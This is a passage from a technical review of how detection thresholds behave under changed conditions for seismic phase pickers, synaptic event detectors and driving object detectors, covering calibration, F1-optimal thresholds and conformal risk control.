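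Huang and colleagues retrained PhaseNet alongside a second network that penalises badly shaped traces, and the number of S waves with an accurate pick above 0.7 rose by 64%. Lowering the threshold for S waves alone might have recovered many of the same picks without retraining, but would also have produced more false ones.

### Thresholds in the 2021 benchmark

*Which picker fits my data?* (Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues, 2021) compared six neural detectors on eight datasets. The models are several years old, but seismologists still use PhaseNet and EQTransformer widely. The detection task was to decide whether a 30-second window contained the first arrival of an earthquake. It used only six of the datasets because the other two had no suitable noise recordings. The table gives the threshold with the best F1 for PhaseNet, EQTransformer and CRED, an earlier detector that EQTransformer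 extends.

| Dataset | CRED threshold | EQTransformer threshold | EQTransformer AUC | PhaseNet threshold | PhaseNet AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSTANCE (Italy) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| SCEDC (Southern California) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| ETHZ (Switzerland) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| LenDB (worldwide, local earthquakes) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
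| STEAD (worldwide, mostly local) | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GEOFON (mostly distant earthquakes) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

Each row shows a model trained on that dataset, with a threshold chosen on held-out data from the same dataset. The table therefore mixes the effects of retraining with differences between the datasets, and does not show how one frozen model drifts. It does show that each trained model needs its own threshold. Anyone who replaced the STEAD version of EQTransformer with the INSTANCE version but kept the threshold at 0.72 would probably miss many earthquakes that the new model ranks correctly.

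The labels may account for some of the variation. CRED and EQTransformer use the same definition of when an earthquake is under way, and their best thresholds are low on the same three datasets. For most local earthquakes, this definition requires analysts to have marked both the P and the S wave. Many ETHZ recordings lack one of these marks, so their earthquakes count as noise in training, which should lower the scores of similar earthquakes. LenDB has no hand-picked S waves and GEOFON has few. For such data, Münchmeyer and colleagues started the label at the P wave and ended it 20 seconds later. Both datasets have high thresholds. PhaseNet's score in this task is one minus its noise score, which doesn't require both marks, and its thresholds vary differently across the datasets.

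### Why a calibrated score has an F1 threshold of at most 0.5

F1 can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of detected events, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed events. The denominator equals the number of alarms plus the number of events, since each detected event belongs to both groups.

Suppose the detector raises one more alarm, on an input with a calibrated score s. On average, this adds 2s to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. In a large sample, F1 improves only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. For example, the best threshold is 0.45 for a detector with a best F1 of 0.9, and 0.3 for one with a best F1 of 0.6. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold cannot exceed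 0.5.

EQTransformer's best thresholds of 0.72 and 0.88 break this rule, so its peak scores are not calibrated probabilities. One likely reason is that a window's score is the highest of thousands of readings, so a chance peak in noise can raise it. But the STEAD threshold is weak evidence by itself, because with an AUC of 1.00, hardly any windows have intermediate scores and many thresholds would give almost the same F1.

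The very low thresholds are more convincing evidence of miscalibration. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.01 would imply a best F1 of 0.02. The version of INSTANCE in Myren, Parikh and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty*, has about 824,000 earthquake recordings and 132,000 noise recordings, so even a detector that raised an alarm at everything would have an F1 of 0.93.

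The rule also makes F1 a questionable target for noisy stations. As noise makes earthquakes harder to recognise, the best F1 falls, and the threshold on a calibrated score falls with it. The detector then accepts more doubtful alarms at the stations where a limit on false alarms would require a stricter threshold. Lipton and colleagues show that if a score carries no information, raising an alarm at every input gives the best F1.

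*Seismic event classification with a lightweight Fourier Neural Operator model* (bin Waheed and Eisner, 2025) tested a picker called GPD on small earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing. At the best threshold the study found, GPD raised an alarm on all 1,000 test windows, half of which were noise. Its F1 was 0.667, the score of any detector that raises an alarm on every window.

### One trained model on unfamiliar data

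Bin Waheed and Eisner used the published weights of PhaseNet and EQTransformer without retraining, so their results show more directly what happens when a fixed model is applied to new data. PhaseNet's best threshold was 0.85, well above its developers' 0.5. At 0.85, it missed 15 of 500 earthquakes and raised three false alarms on 500 noise windows. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose each threshold on the same windows they used for testing.

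They also plotted F1 against the threshold at different signal-to-noise ratios, counting a detection only if enough of the nine stations agreed, either at least three or at least five. As the threshold rises, F1 increases because there are fewer false alarms, then falls because the pickers miss more weak earthquakes. It falls faster when five stations must agree than when three must. Both pickers had a higher F1 on clearer signals, but EQTransformer was more sensitive to the signal-to-noise ratio than PhaseNet. A threshold chosen on clear recordings can therefore be too high for faint earthquakes at the same stations.

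Fonzetti, Bailo and colleagues are testing thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy (*The Impact of Probability Thresholds and Model Training on Phase Picking Performance*, 2026). They compare three sets of PhaseNet weights: one trained on STEAD, one trained on earlier earthquakes in the region, and one fine-tuned on INSTANCE. Their preliminary finding is that the best threshold depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and station layout. Regional training clearly helped in certain noise conditions, but they have not yet published figures.

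Moving a detector to a new dataset sometimes also makes it worse at ranking earthquakes above noise, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Münchmeyer and colleagues tested each trained model on the other datasets. When moved between most datasets of local and regional earthquakes, PhaseNet and EQTransformer kept an average AUC of about 0.94, but no model trained on such earthquakes had an AUC above 0.75 on GEOFON.

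The main cause was the lower frequency of waves from distant earthquakes. The models receive readings in order, without the time between them, so Münchmeyer and colleagues gave them recordings with 20 or 40 readings a second instead of 100. This made the waves appear to vibrate faster and raised the best AUC to 0.91 without retraining.

Lim and colleagues faced the reverse problem at the shale gas site, where 24 geophones in a borehole took 2,000 readings a second. They fed the data directly to models built for 100 readings a second, so each tiny earthquake looked 20 times slower. PhaseNet, with a threshold of 0.3, found 95% of the 38,452 earthquakes in the existing catalogue. EQTransformer needed a threshold of 0.1 to work at all, and even with that setting it found only 46%.

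### Magnitude, distance and the individual station

A detector's sensitivity to earthquakes means little unless it is given for a particular magnitude and distance. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) measures sensitivity this way for two catalogues of the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy. The routine catalogue has 82,356 earthquakes, and the one built with PhaseNet has 900,050. For each station, the study fits a curve that relates the probability of a pick to the earthquake's magnitude and its distance from the station. It uses the same stations for both catalogues.

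| Measure for P waves | Routine catalogue | PhaseNet catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude with a 50% chance of a pick at 50 km, median station | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| Standard deviation of that magnitude between stations | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Distance with a 50% chance of a pick at magnitude 1.5, median station | 16 km | 47 km |

For S waves, the 50% magnitude at 50 km fell even more, from 3.10 to 1.47. These differences come from two ways of making a catalogue, not from changes in one model over time. The curves for each catalogue count only the earthquakes listed in it, so they leave out those it missed entirely, most of them presumably small.

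PhaseNet is more sensitive at the typical station, but its performance varies more from station to station. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.65 means the ground must move about 4.5 times as much. At station GIGS, the chance of a P pick rises from 1% to 99% over 1.84 magnitude units. If other stations have equally steep curves, a magnitude 1.73 earthquake 50 km away has a 50% chance of being picked at the median station, about 96% at a station one standard deviation better, and about 4% at a station one standard deviation worse.

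A single network-wide threshold therefore gives each station a different operating point. Raising it to reduce false picks at a few noisy stations discards good picks at the others, and lowering it to help the insensitive stations may add many false picks across the network. Separate thresholds would help where a station's scores are only shifted, but much less where noise obscures the signal.

Wilson, Wolin and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling seismic network detection thresholds using production picking algorithms*, found that quiet, well-placed stations make a network much more sensitive than a large number of noisy ones. But the Italian stations had the same noise in both catalogues, so noise explains the wider spread only if it affects PhaseNet more than the routine method. The Italian study suggests noise, waveforms and local ground conditions as possible causes, but doesn't separate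 them. Separating them would require each station's false positive rate, so that the stations' sensitivities could be compared at the same rate.

### Local tuning and retraining

The easiest repair is to have analysts mark every arrival on a few days of local recordings, run the picker at a very low threshold, and count the correct and false picks that would remain at each higher threshold. This requires no retraining, but the sample can quickly become too small for precise estimates. With 200 marked arrivals, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for each of 20 stations would leave an average of only ten arrivals per station.

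The days also have to resemble ordinary operation. A continuous picker reads 2,880 half-minute windows a day at each station, and in a quiet region nearly all of them contain no earthquake. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 29 false alarms per station per day, and 5% would produce 144. Münchmeyer and colleagues suggest that 5% may be fine in an active region with good software for combining stations, whereas a quiet region with simpler software might need less than 1%. They warn that their benchmark, which used preselected windows, is only a rough guide to performance on continuous recordings.

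Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on local data, can also improve the ranking but needs many more labels. Myren and colleagues trained 720 versions of PhaseNet to compare fine-tuning on INSTANCE with training from scratch. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the best sensitivity to P waves with about 10,000 local recordings, but training from scratch was better with about 30,000 or more. Freezing half the network during fine-tuning gave poor results.

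Fine-tuning didn't remove the need to choose a threshold. Myren and colleagues reset it for each of the 720 models, using a separate set of about 30,000 recordings. That set is three times the size of their smallest training set, so a small seismic network with only 10,000 labelled recordings in total might not do as well.

### Confirmation by several stations

A network can also use a low threshold at each station and rely on agreement between stations to remove false picks. Suppose noise triggers each of nine stations independently in 5% of windows. The table shows how often different rules would raise an alarm.

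| Rule | Noise only | Earthquake with a 60% chance at each station | Fainter earthquake with a 30% chance at each station |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular station | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| At least three of nine | 0.8% | 97% | 54% |
| At least five of nine | 0.003% | 73% | 10% |

Requiring three stations to agree lowers both error rates here. Requiring five almost eliminates false alarms but misses most of the faint earthquakes unless the operator lowers the threshold at each station. Operators therefore have to choose the threshold and the number of stations together, as bin Waheed and Eisner also concluded. Requiring more stations favours larger earthquakes and places where stations are close together. The Italian study requires eight stations, and with that requirement PhaseNet lowers the smallest magnitude the network reliably detects from 1.6 to 0.5 at the median location.

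The calculation assumes that stations make independent mistakes, but they often don't. At the shale gas site, Lim and colleagues accepted an event when at least four geophones had P picks within 0.2 seconds. They inspected 250 of the new events that PhaseNet had found. Only 56% were earthquakes from the fracturing, while 35% were waves that travelled down the borehole array instead of up and appeared only during working hours. These waves were real vibrations at many geophones, so a stricter rule would not necessarily have removed them.

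Lim and colleagues used the geometry of the array instead. A P wave from an earthquake below the geophones should reach the deepest one first and then move up at roughly 4,700 metres a second, its speed in shale. A filter based on this pattern cut the share of unwanted events from 44% to 3%. Because the filter keeps only the middle 90% of the speeds measured for genuine earthquakes, it also discards about one in ten of them. It also requires operators to know where the earthquakes will come from, which operators of a regional network usually don't.

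A low threshold can also produce more picks than the software that groups them into earthquakes can handle. Yu, Liu and Cai (2026), in *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?*, dealt with this by fixing the number of picks. They kept 265,962 P picks and as many S picks from two days of Californian recordings, choosing them by either the picker's score or signal-to-noise ratio. Choosing by signal-to-noise ratio, with S waves measured on horizontal motion, recovered 64% of the 2,340 catalogued earthquakes, compared with 58% when they used the picker's score.

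Nearly all of those earthquakes came from one day during the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence. The picker's score did better on the quieter day, which had only 67 earthquakes. Yu and colleagues caution that such scores may not be calibrated across stations or dates, and that operators should test either method on their own continuous data. Operators who test on only a few hand-picked days of aftershocks could easily choose the wrong method for the rest of the year.

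## Synaptic event detectors when events shrink or slow down

Neuroscientists who count the tiny currents in nerve cells are most likely to miss the smallest ones. Nerve cells communicate at synapses, where one cell releases packets of a chemical and the next cell responds with a brief current. The first cell also releases single packets at random. The current caused by a single packet, called a mini, lasts for milliseconds and often measures less than 10 picoamperes (pA, trillionths of an ampere). An electrode on the receiving cell records minis on top of electrical noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1–5 pA.

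A typical study runs a detector over recordings from treated and untreated cells and compares the average size and frequency of the minis. By convention, a change in size means the receiving cell responds more or less strongly, and a change in frequency means the sending cells release packets more or less often. Missing many minis wouldn't spoil the comparison if the detector missed the same share in both groups, but a treatment that makes minis smaller or slower changes that share.

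### How a change in size looks like a change in frequency

Greger and Watson (2025), in *‘Mini analysis’ misrepresents changes in synaptic properties due to incomplete event detection*, simulated an hour of minis at an average of one per second. Their sizes were lognormally distributed, with many small events and a few large ones. They added realistic noise and ran a standard detector, which compares the recording with a template of a typical mini. The true mean size was 6.88 pA, but the detected events averaged 9.79 pA and occurred at only 0.58 per second.

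The chance of detecting an event rises with its size along a smooth, S-shaped curve. This makes missed events hard to notice, because the sizes of the detected events still form a plausible histogram with a peak and a long tail. In the simulation, the peak was at 5.9 pA instead of the true 2.7 pA.

Greger and Watson then changed one property at a time. The starting values in the table differ because the simulations used different noise levels and event shapes.

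| What changed | Detected frequency (per second) | Mean detected size (pA) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise, from 1.47 to 2.08 pA | 0.57 → 0.40 | 9.9 → 12.0 |
| Every event 4 pA larger | 0.38 → 0.80 | 11.5 → 11.6 |
| Events several times slower | 0.54 → 0.44 | 10.6 → 13.1 |
| Three times as many events | 0.4 → 1.1 | 11.7 → 12.6 |

Only the last row would lead a researcher to roughly the right conclusion. Making every event larger doubled the detected frequency and left the mean size almost unchanged. Slowing the events made them seem rarer and larger, although their true frequency and sizes were the same. This happened only when the slowing was substantial, and Greger and Watson note that the size of the effect depends on the detector.

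Suppose eight minis occur in a minute, with sizes of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18 pA, and the detector finds every event of at least 6 pA. It reports four events with a mean of 11.5 pA. If each mini grows by 2 pA, it reports six events with a mean of 11.2 pA. The mean barely changes because the four original detections are larger, but two small events now reach 6 pA and pull the average down. A drug that shrank these enlarged minis back to their original sizes would seem to make minis rarer and slightly larger.

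Greger and Watson found a similar result in six neurons from mouse brain slices. Changing a cell's membrane voltage from −70 to −90 millivolts should make each mini about 1.3 times as large without changing how many occur. The detected frequency rose by 50%, while the mean size rose by only 10%, from 8.5 to 9.4 pA. They treat the size as unchanged because the increase wasn't statistically significant, but six cells are too few to rule out a real 10% increase.

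### A neural network in noisier recordings

A learned detector might do better than the old one used in that study. O'Neill, Baccino-Calace and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning framework for automated and generalized synaptic event analysis*, trained a neural network called miniML on about 30,000 short recording segments, most from the mouse cerebellum. The network gives each 12-millisecond window a score between 0 and 1, and the software records a mini where the score peaks above a threshold of 0.5.

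For their benchmark, O'Neill and colleagues used drugs to block all synaptic currents in real cells, recorded the remaining noise, and added synthetic minis at known times. They varied the minis' average size to give signal-to-noise ratios of 2–15 decibels, the range they had found in 170 real recordings. With the usual conversion for amplitudes, the average mini was 1.3 to 5.6 times the standard deviation of the noise.

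The older methods ran at fixed settings, such as 4 pA for a simple size threshold and five standard deviations of the output for deconvolution, a template-based method. Every method lost sensitivity as the noise increased, but the network and deconvolution kept the most. The network was the only method that raised no false alarms at any noise level.

That is an advantage, but it doesn't solve the problem of missed events in the simulation. If a network's sensitivity falls while it stays free of false alarms, the user also gets no warning that it is missing small minis.

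Changing the threshold may not help either. O'Neill and colleagues varied it from 0.025 to 0.975 and found nearly the same number of events, with false alarms only at the lowest setting. They present this as robustness, since users don't have to pick the threshold carefully, but it also implies that hardly any windows had intermediate scores. If the same is true in noisier recordings, the minis that the network misses score close to zero, and lowering the threshold won't recover them.

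The network performed better than the template methods when the synthetic minis decayed faster or more slowly than usual, but larger differences in shape impaired it. O'Neill and colleagues therefore retrained only its later layers for new kinds of recording. They tested this on recordings of voltage instead of current, in which minis are slower and point the other way. With 400 labelled examples, the retrained network classified 95.4% of segments correctly, compared with 96.1% for a network trained from scratch on almost ten times as many.

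In 15 cells where both current and voltage were recorded, the original network detected 0.49 minis per second in the current and the retrained one detected 0.54 in the voltage. This agreement is reassuring, although both networks could be missing the same small events.

Retraining could not make up for a very weak signal. In recordings that used a fluorescent protein to show voltage, the retrained network had 93% precision but found only 38% of the minis that an electrode picked up in the same cells. Template matching found 25% and deconvolution 9%.

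### Laboratories that disagree about the same recording

Sevigny, Schrank and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing and Benchmarking Machine Learning and Traditional Synaptic Event Detection Pipelines* that synthetic minis may not represent real ones well, so they used a careful hand count by an experienced electrophysiologist as their standard. Scoring three minutes of recording by hand can take an hour or more.

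Sevigny and colleagues first sent identical recordings to several laboratories, each of which used its own method. Some checked every event above 5 pA by hand, while others used automatic thresholds of three or five standard deviations of the noise. The results differed significantly in the average size of events and the time between them. The researchers conclude that the laboratories set different inclusion thresholds.

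They then compared several detectors, including a version of miniML trained on their own recordings, with the expert's count. They scored agreement with F-beta, a variant of F1 that can weight false alarms and misses differently. Their miniML network scored 0.66 on excitatory currents, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 0.61 on inhibitory currents, which make it less likely to. A second human counter scored 0.80 on the excitatory currents and did not differ significantly from the network on the inhibitory ones. Every method, including the second person's count, agreed less with the expert on smaller events.

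These scores may barely reflect missed events. For a smaller test on another laboratory's recordings, Sevigny and colleagues give a beta of 0.3, which makes one false alarm count as much as about 11 misses. If they used the same value in the main comparison, a detector could miss many small events and still score well.

The recordings came from mice that had received either alcohol or salt water. Some detectors found three to four times as many events as the expert, but nearly all led to the same conclusion as the expert's counts, that alcohol had no significant effect on average event size or frequency. The exception was the second human counter, who found a significant increase in the frequency of excitatory currents. Sevigny and colleagues suggest that the extra detections may have been equally common in both groups. They may be right, but an experiment with no clear effect can't show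 whether researchers using these detectors would attribute a real change to the right cause.

People classify synaptic events more consistently when they share a model. Winchester, Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible supervised learning-assisted classification of spontaneous synaptic waveforms with Eventer*, had 15 students classify possible minis, with groups of five working on the same recording. The average correlation between two students' choices was 0.45, and it rose to 0.76 when they all used one model trained by an expert.

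But the students were now agreeing with that expert, who may also have missed small events. Sevigny and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their benchmark, where the expert had taught the person who labelled the network's training data. A threshold tuned to human labels can only be as reliable as those labels, which are least reliable for the small events whose loss distorts the comparison.

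### Setting one limit for all recordings

A detector's threshold can be set for each recording from that recording's own noise. Like adaptive thresholds in radar, this should keep false alarms steady, but it can create a false difference between groups. Sevigny and colleagues tested such a rule, using multipliers they had chosen on a few hand-counted recordings.

Suppose two groups of cells have identical minis, with the size distribution and frequency from Greger and Watson's simulation. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.47 pA in one group and 2.08 pA in the other. Setting the threshold at four standard deviations gives 5.9 pA for the quiet group and 8.3 pA for the noisy one. If the detector finds everything above its threshold and nothing below, the results are:

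| Threshold | Quiet group | Noisy group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, 5.9 and 8.3 pA | 0.42 per second, mean 11.8 pA | 0.26 per second, mean 14.8 pA |
| Common, 8.3 pA | 0.26 per second, mean 14.8 pA | 0.26 per second, mean 14.8 pA |

With separate thresholds, minis in the noisy group seem 38% rarer and 25% larger. Tuning each condition for the best F1 can also create false differences, even if the noise is equal. As the Gaussian example showed, the best threshold can move in either direction when events shrink, so each condition may end up with a different minimum detectable size. An experiment that compares two groups needs the same chance of detecting a mini of a given size and shape in both, whereas a seismic network can reasonably give each station its own threshold if the aim is to find more earthquakes.

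Greger and Watson therefore recommend applying the limit from the noisiest recording to all of them, and discarding recordings that are much noisier than the rest. They suggest setting the limit at four standard deviations of that recording's noise, or measuring it directly. To measure it, they multiplied the sizes of minis recorded at −70 millivolts by 1.3 and compared them with those recorded at −90. The two histograms matched for large events and separated below 6.2 pA, where the detector had started to miss minis at −70. This was 3.9 times the noise in their noisiest recording. If a treatment slows the minis, the limit should come from the slower ones, since the detector starts missing those at larger sizes.

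Using the same limit for all recordings prevents differences in noise from producing a false effect, but it can't show whether minis have become larger or more frequent. In the example with eight minis, the limit was the same before and after, and the change in size still looked like a change in frequency.

Kim, Tsien and Alger (2012), in *An Improved Test for Detecting Multiplicative Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling*, offer a partial solution for cases where a treatment multiplies the size of every mini by the same factor. In one of their examples, all sizes double, but the usual comparison gives a factor of only 1.45 when the detection limit is 10 pA. They divide the treated sizes by a trial factor, discard any that fall below the limit, and compare the rest with the control group. They repeat this with other factors until the two distributions match as closely as possible. If the treatment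 did multiply every size by one factor, the number of events left in each group should also give a fair comparison of frequency.

They applied the method to slices of rat brain after blocking the cells' activity for several days. The best scaling factor was 1.18, compared with 1.27 from a simple fit, and they concluded that all the synapses had strengthened in proportion. Two results weaken the evidence for this. Matching the averages instead of the whole distributions gave a factor of 1.26, which should be close to 1.18 if the scaling is purely proportional. The best match had a p-value of 0.041, which counts as agreement only because they set the threshold for a significant difference at 0.0001.

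### Measuring what the detector misses

Simulation can show how many events of each size a detector misses in a particular cell. Dervinis and Major (2025), in *A novel method for reliably measuring miniature and spontaneous postsynaptic events*, recorded the voltage in 14 rat neurons, then blocked the miniature postsynaptic events (minis) with drugs and recorded the noise alone. They added simulated minis of known size to that noise and counted how many of them each of three detectors found.

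On the same real recordings, the three detectors found 94.7, 74.3 and 8.2 minis per second, with mean sizes of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.21 millivolts. The mean size was larger for the detectors that found fewer minis, which would happen if they mainly missed small ones. The three detectors also separate overlapping minis differently, so size may not explain all of the difference in rates.

Once the chance of detecting events of a given size is known, a researcher can estimate their true number by dividing the number detected by that chance. This correction is useful near the detection limit. If a detector finds half of all 5 pA minis and detects 40, the true number is probably about 80. Far below the limit, the estimate is too uncertain to be of much use. If the detector finds only 2% of 3 pA minis and detects three, the estimate is 150 with a standard error of nearly 90.

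*Average miniature post-synaptic potential size is inversely proportional to membrane capacitance*, a companion paper, adjusts the whole population of simulated minis until the detector's output on simulated recordings matches its output on real ones in size and rise time. This avoids dividing by very small probabilities, but the estimate for the smallest minis then depends heavily on which kinds of population the simulation allows.

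Retraining the detector for each condition can bring back the problem of separate thresholds in a less visible form. O'Neill and colleagues studied fruit flies with a mutation that removes part of a receptor, which makes minis smaller and faster. They retrained one network for normal flies and another for the mutants, and detected minis that were 54% smaller and 64% less frequent in the mutants. They caution that missed small events may explain part of the drop in frequency.

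The two networks may also have different detection limits, even if both use a threshold of 0.5. Running both networks on recordings from both groups of flies would show how much of the difference between groups depends on the choice of network. It would be better to train one network on examples from both groups, then add synthetic minis of the same sizes and shapes to noise recordings from each. If the network detects more of the synthetic minis in one group's noise, part of the apparent biological difference comes from the detector.

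## Object detectors for driving in fog, rain and at a distance

A car's camera detector is also most likely to miss objects that look small and faint, such as distant pedestrians and vehicles. For each image, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "person", and a score. Software removes duplicate boxes and any that score below the threshold. Only the remaining boxes reach the programs that track objects and plan braking. If the threshold is 0.25, the default in the YOLO family of detectors, the car will not brake for a pedestrian whose box scores 0.24 unless another sensor detects them.

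Researchers usually count a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Researchers report precision or the number of false alarms per image rather than a false positive rate, because an image has no definite number of places where a car could be but isn't.

The best threshold differs between detectors even on the same images. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, compared the detectors ATSS and Faster R-CNN on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs averaging 7.3 labelled objects each. Without a threshold, ATSS output about 86 boxes per photograph. Combined error was lowest at a threshold of around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and each threshold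 left about six boxes per photograph.

### How weather and distance affect detection

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, measured how the score a YOLOv5 detector gave a single car changed as the car approached a camera from 20 metres away, in an indoor hall with artificial rain and fog. The detector was trained on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. In daylight, fog greatly lowered the score until the car was close. In the dark, scores were much lower than by day and the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The only light in the dark tests came from the car itself, so conditions were harsher than on most streets.

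In uniform fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At distance d and visibility V, the remaining share is therefore about e^(−3d/V). If visibility is 150 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. Visibility in the test hall was about 8 metres, so at 20 metres the car would have had almost no contrast.

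Distance also makes objects smaller. A pedestrian four times as far away covers a sixteenth as many pixels. When Nicolas Carion and colleagues introduced the detector DETR in 2020, its average precision on COCO was 61% for large objects and 21% for small ones, meaning those that cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. (Average precision summarises precision and sensitivity over all thresholds.)

Some of the apparent loss on tiny objects may come from how researchers mark boxes as correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which covers people in infrared drone images, argues that the overlap test is unreliable at such sizes. A box that is two pixels too far right and two too low has an overlap of 0.92 if the object is 100 pixels wide and high, but only 0.47 if it is 10 pixels wide and high. In the smaller case, the error counts as both a missed person and a false alarm. A threshold tuned on those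 labels would also be wrong.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of driving images taken in bad weather and at night. The table shows the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather.

| Condition | Test images | Pedestrian sensitivity | Pedestrian precision | Car sensitivity | Car precision |
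|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | 55% | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| Fog | 490 | 45% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 42% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Snow | 496 | 47% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| Night | 487 | 36% | 74% | 60% | 69% |

The detector missed more pedestrians, but its precision on them stayed about the same. The YOLO software normally reports these figures at the threshold that gives the best F1 on each test set, so a detector with a threshold fixed in clear weather could miss even more.

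Bad conditions can increase false detections more than misses. On clear days, Faster R-CNN found 81% of cars with a precision of only 48%, which suggests a low threshold. At night it found 69% of cars, and its precision fell to 18%.

The detectors' average precision fell by at most 3% in fog, compared with 50–63% at night. But this measure gives four classes equal weight, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. YOLO11m did better on those buses and on trucks than it had in clear weather, which masked a 10% fall for pedestrians. The ACDC images also come from different places and cameras than the clear-weather images, so weather isn't the only difference.

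### Thresholds and scores tuned before the weather changes

Oksuz and colleagues tuned a threshold for each class on validation images that resembled the training data, then kept those thresholds for new data. For driving, they trained Faster R-CNN on nuImages and tested it on 45,000 images from BDD100K, taken in other cities with other cameras, some at night or in bad weather. The detector missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its boxes were false. Their tuning method normally brings these two error rates closer together. In a similar test on everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 52% of the objects and 49% of its boxes were false.

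Adding simulated blur, noise and weather to the driving images raised the miss rate to 75%, while the share of false boxes stayed at about 12%. The thresholds were evidently too high for the new conditions. Lower thresholds would have recovered some of the missed objects, but perhaps not most, since the BDD100K images also average about twice as many labelled objects as the nuImages validation images.

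In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested whether rescaling the scores helps in fog. They trained the detector Deformable DETR on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Using 250 other scenes without added fog, they fitted a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression) to convert each box's raw score into its expected overlap with a real object. They applied the detector and the conversion to scenes with simulated fog, at visibilities of 150, 300 and 600 metres.

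| Error, in percentage points | No added fog, raw scores | No added fog, rescaled | Fog, raw scores | Fog, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between score and overlap, averaged over boxes with similar scores | 20.3 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Gap between score and overlap for individual boxes | 26.0 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Combined detection error | 57.2 | 56.8 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

The conversion nearly halved the average gap in fog, even though Kuzucu and colleagues had fitted it without foggy images. But individual box scores were still off by 21 points on average. The detection error did not improve, which was expected because the conversion keeps the boxes in the same order. That error combines misses, false boxes and badly placed boxes, so it doesn't show how much of the damage was to box placement.

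A well-calibrated detector can also miss many objects, because calibration error is measured only on the boxes it outputs. Mahin and colleagues report calibration errors of about 2% or less for their YOLO detectors in every condition, including the nights when YOLO11m found only 36% of pedestrians. Oksuz and colleagues lowered detectors' calibration error without changing their average precision by adding one-pixel boxes with a score of zero to the output.

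### A promised miss rate for each kind of weather

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a separate threshold for each weather condition and left the detector, a large YOLO model trained on COCO, unchanged. They used real traffic photographs from DAWN (256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in sand and 203 in snow) and about 8,000 images from BDD100K, divided by weather and time of day.

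Their method, conformal risk control, starts from a limit on misses. For each calibration image, they calculate the share of labelled objects that the detector misses at a given threshold. If R is the average of these shares over n images and α is the limit, they choose the highest threshold for which

(nR + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 represents one more image in which the detector misses everything, to allow for the uncertainty of a small sample. With 128 fog images and a limit of 20%, the average share of missed objects in those images must be at most 19.4%.

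The method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most 20% if the image is exchangeable with the calibration images. In practice, the new image has to come from the same mix of fog densities, roads and cameras. The limit applies to an average, so the detector can miss far more than 20% of the objects in a particular image. It also doesn't apply to each class separately. If every image contained nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector that found every car but missed every pedestrian would miss 10% of the objects, which is within the limit.

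Taylor and colleagues calibrated on a random half of the images for each condition, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times. With a single threshold for all the DAWN images, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of the splits. With separate thresholds, it missed 18.8–19.4% in every condition and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Night images were much harder. A threshold set on clear-day images missed 28–36% of objects in the BDD100K night images. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The clear-day threshold was wrong for night, but the detector also ranked its detections too poorly for any threshold to give both few misses and few false alarms.

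Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the user choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The software keeps a box if its calibrated probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1+λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. This is the cost rule from the start of this report in different notation. They fitted a model on 21,831 BDD100K training images to estimate the probability from the box's score, size, position and neighbours, and from other outputs of the detector.

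By this measure, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no benefit. Their total cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This is compatible with the fog result. More real objects have low scores in fog, so a limit on misses requires a lower threshold there. But the threshold with the lowest total cost changes only if fog changes how often a box with a given score is real.

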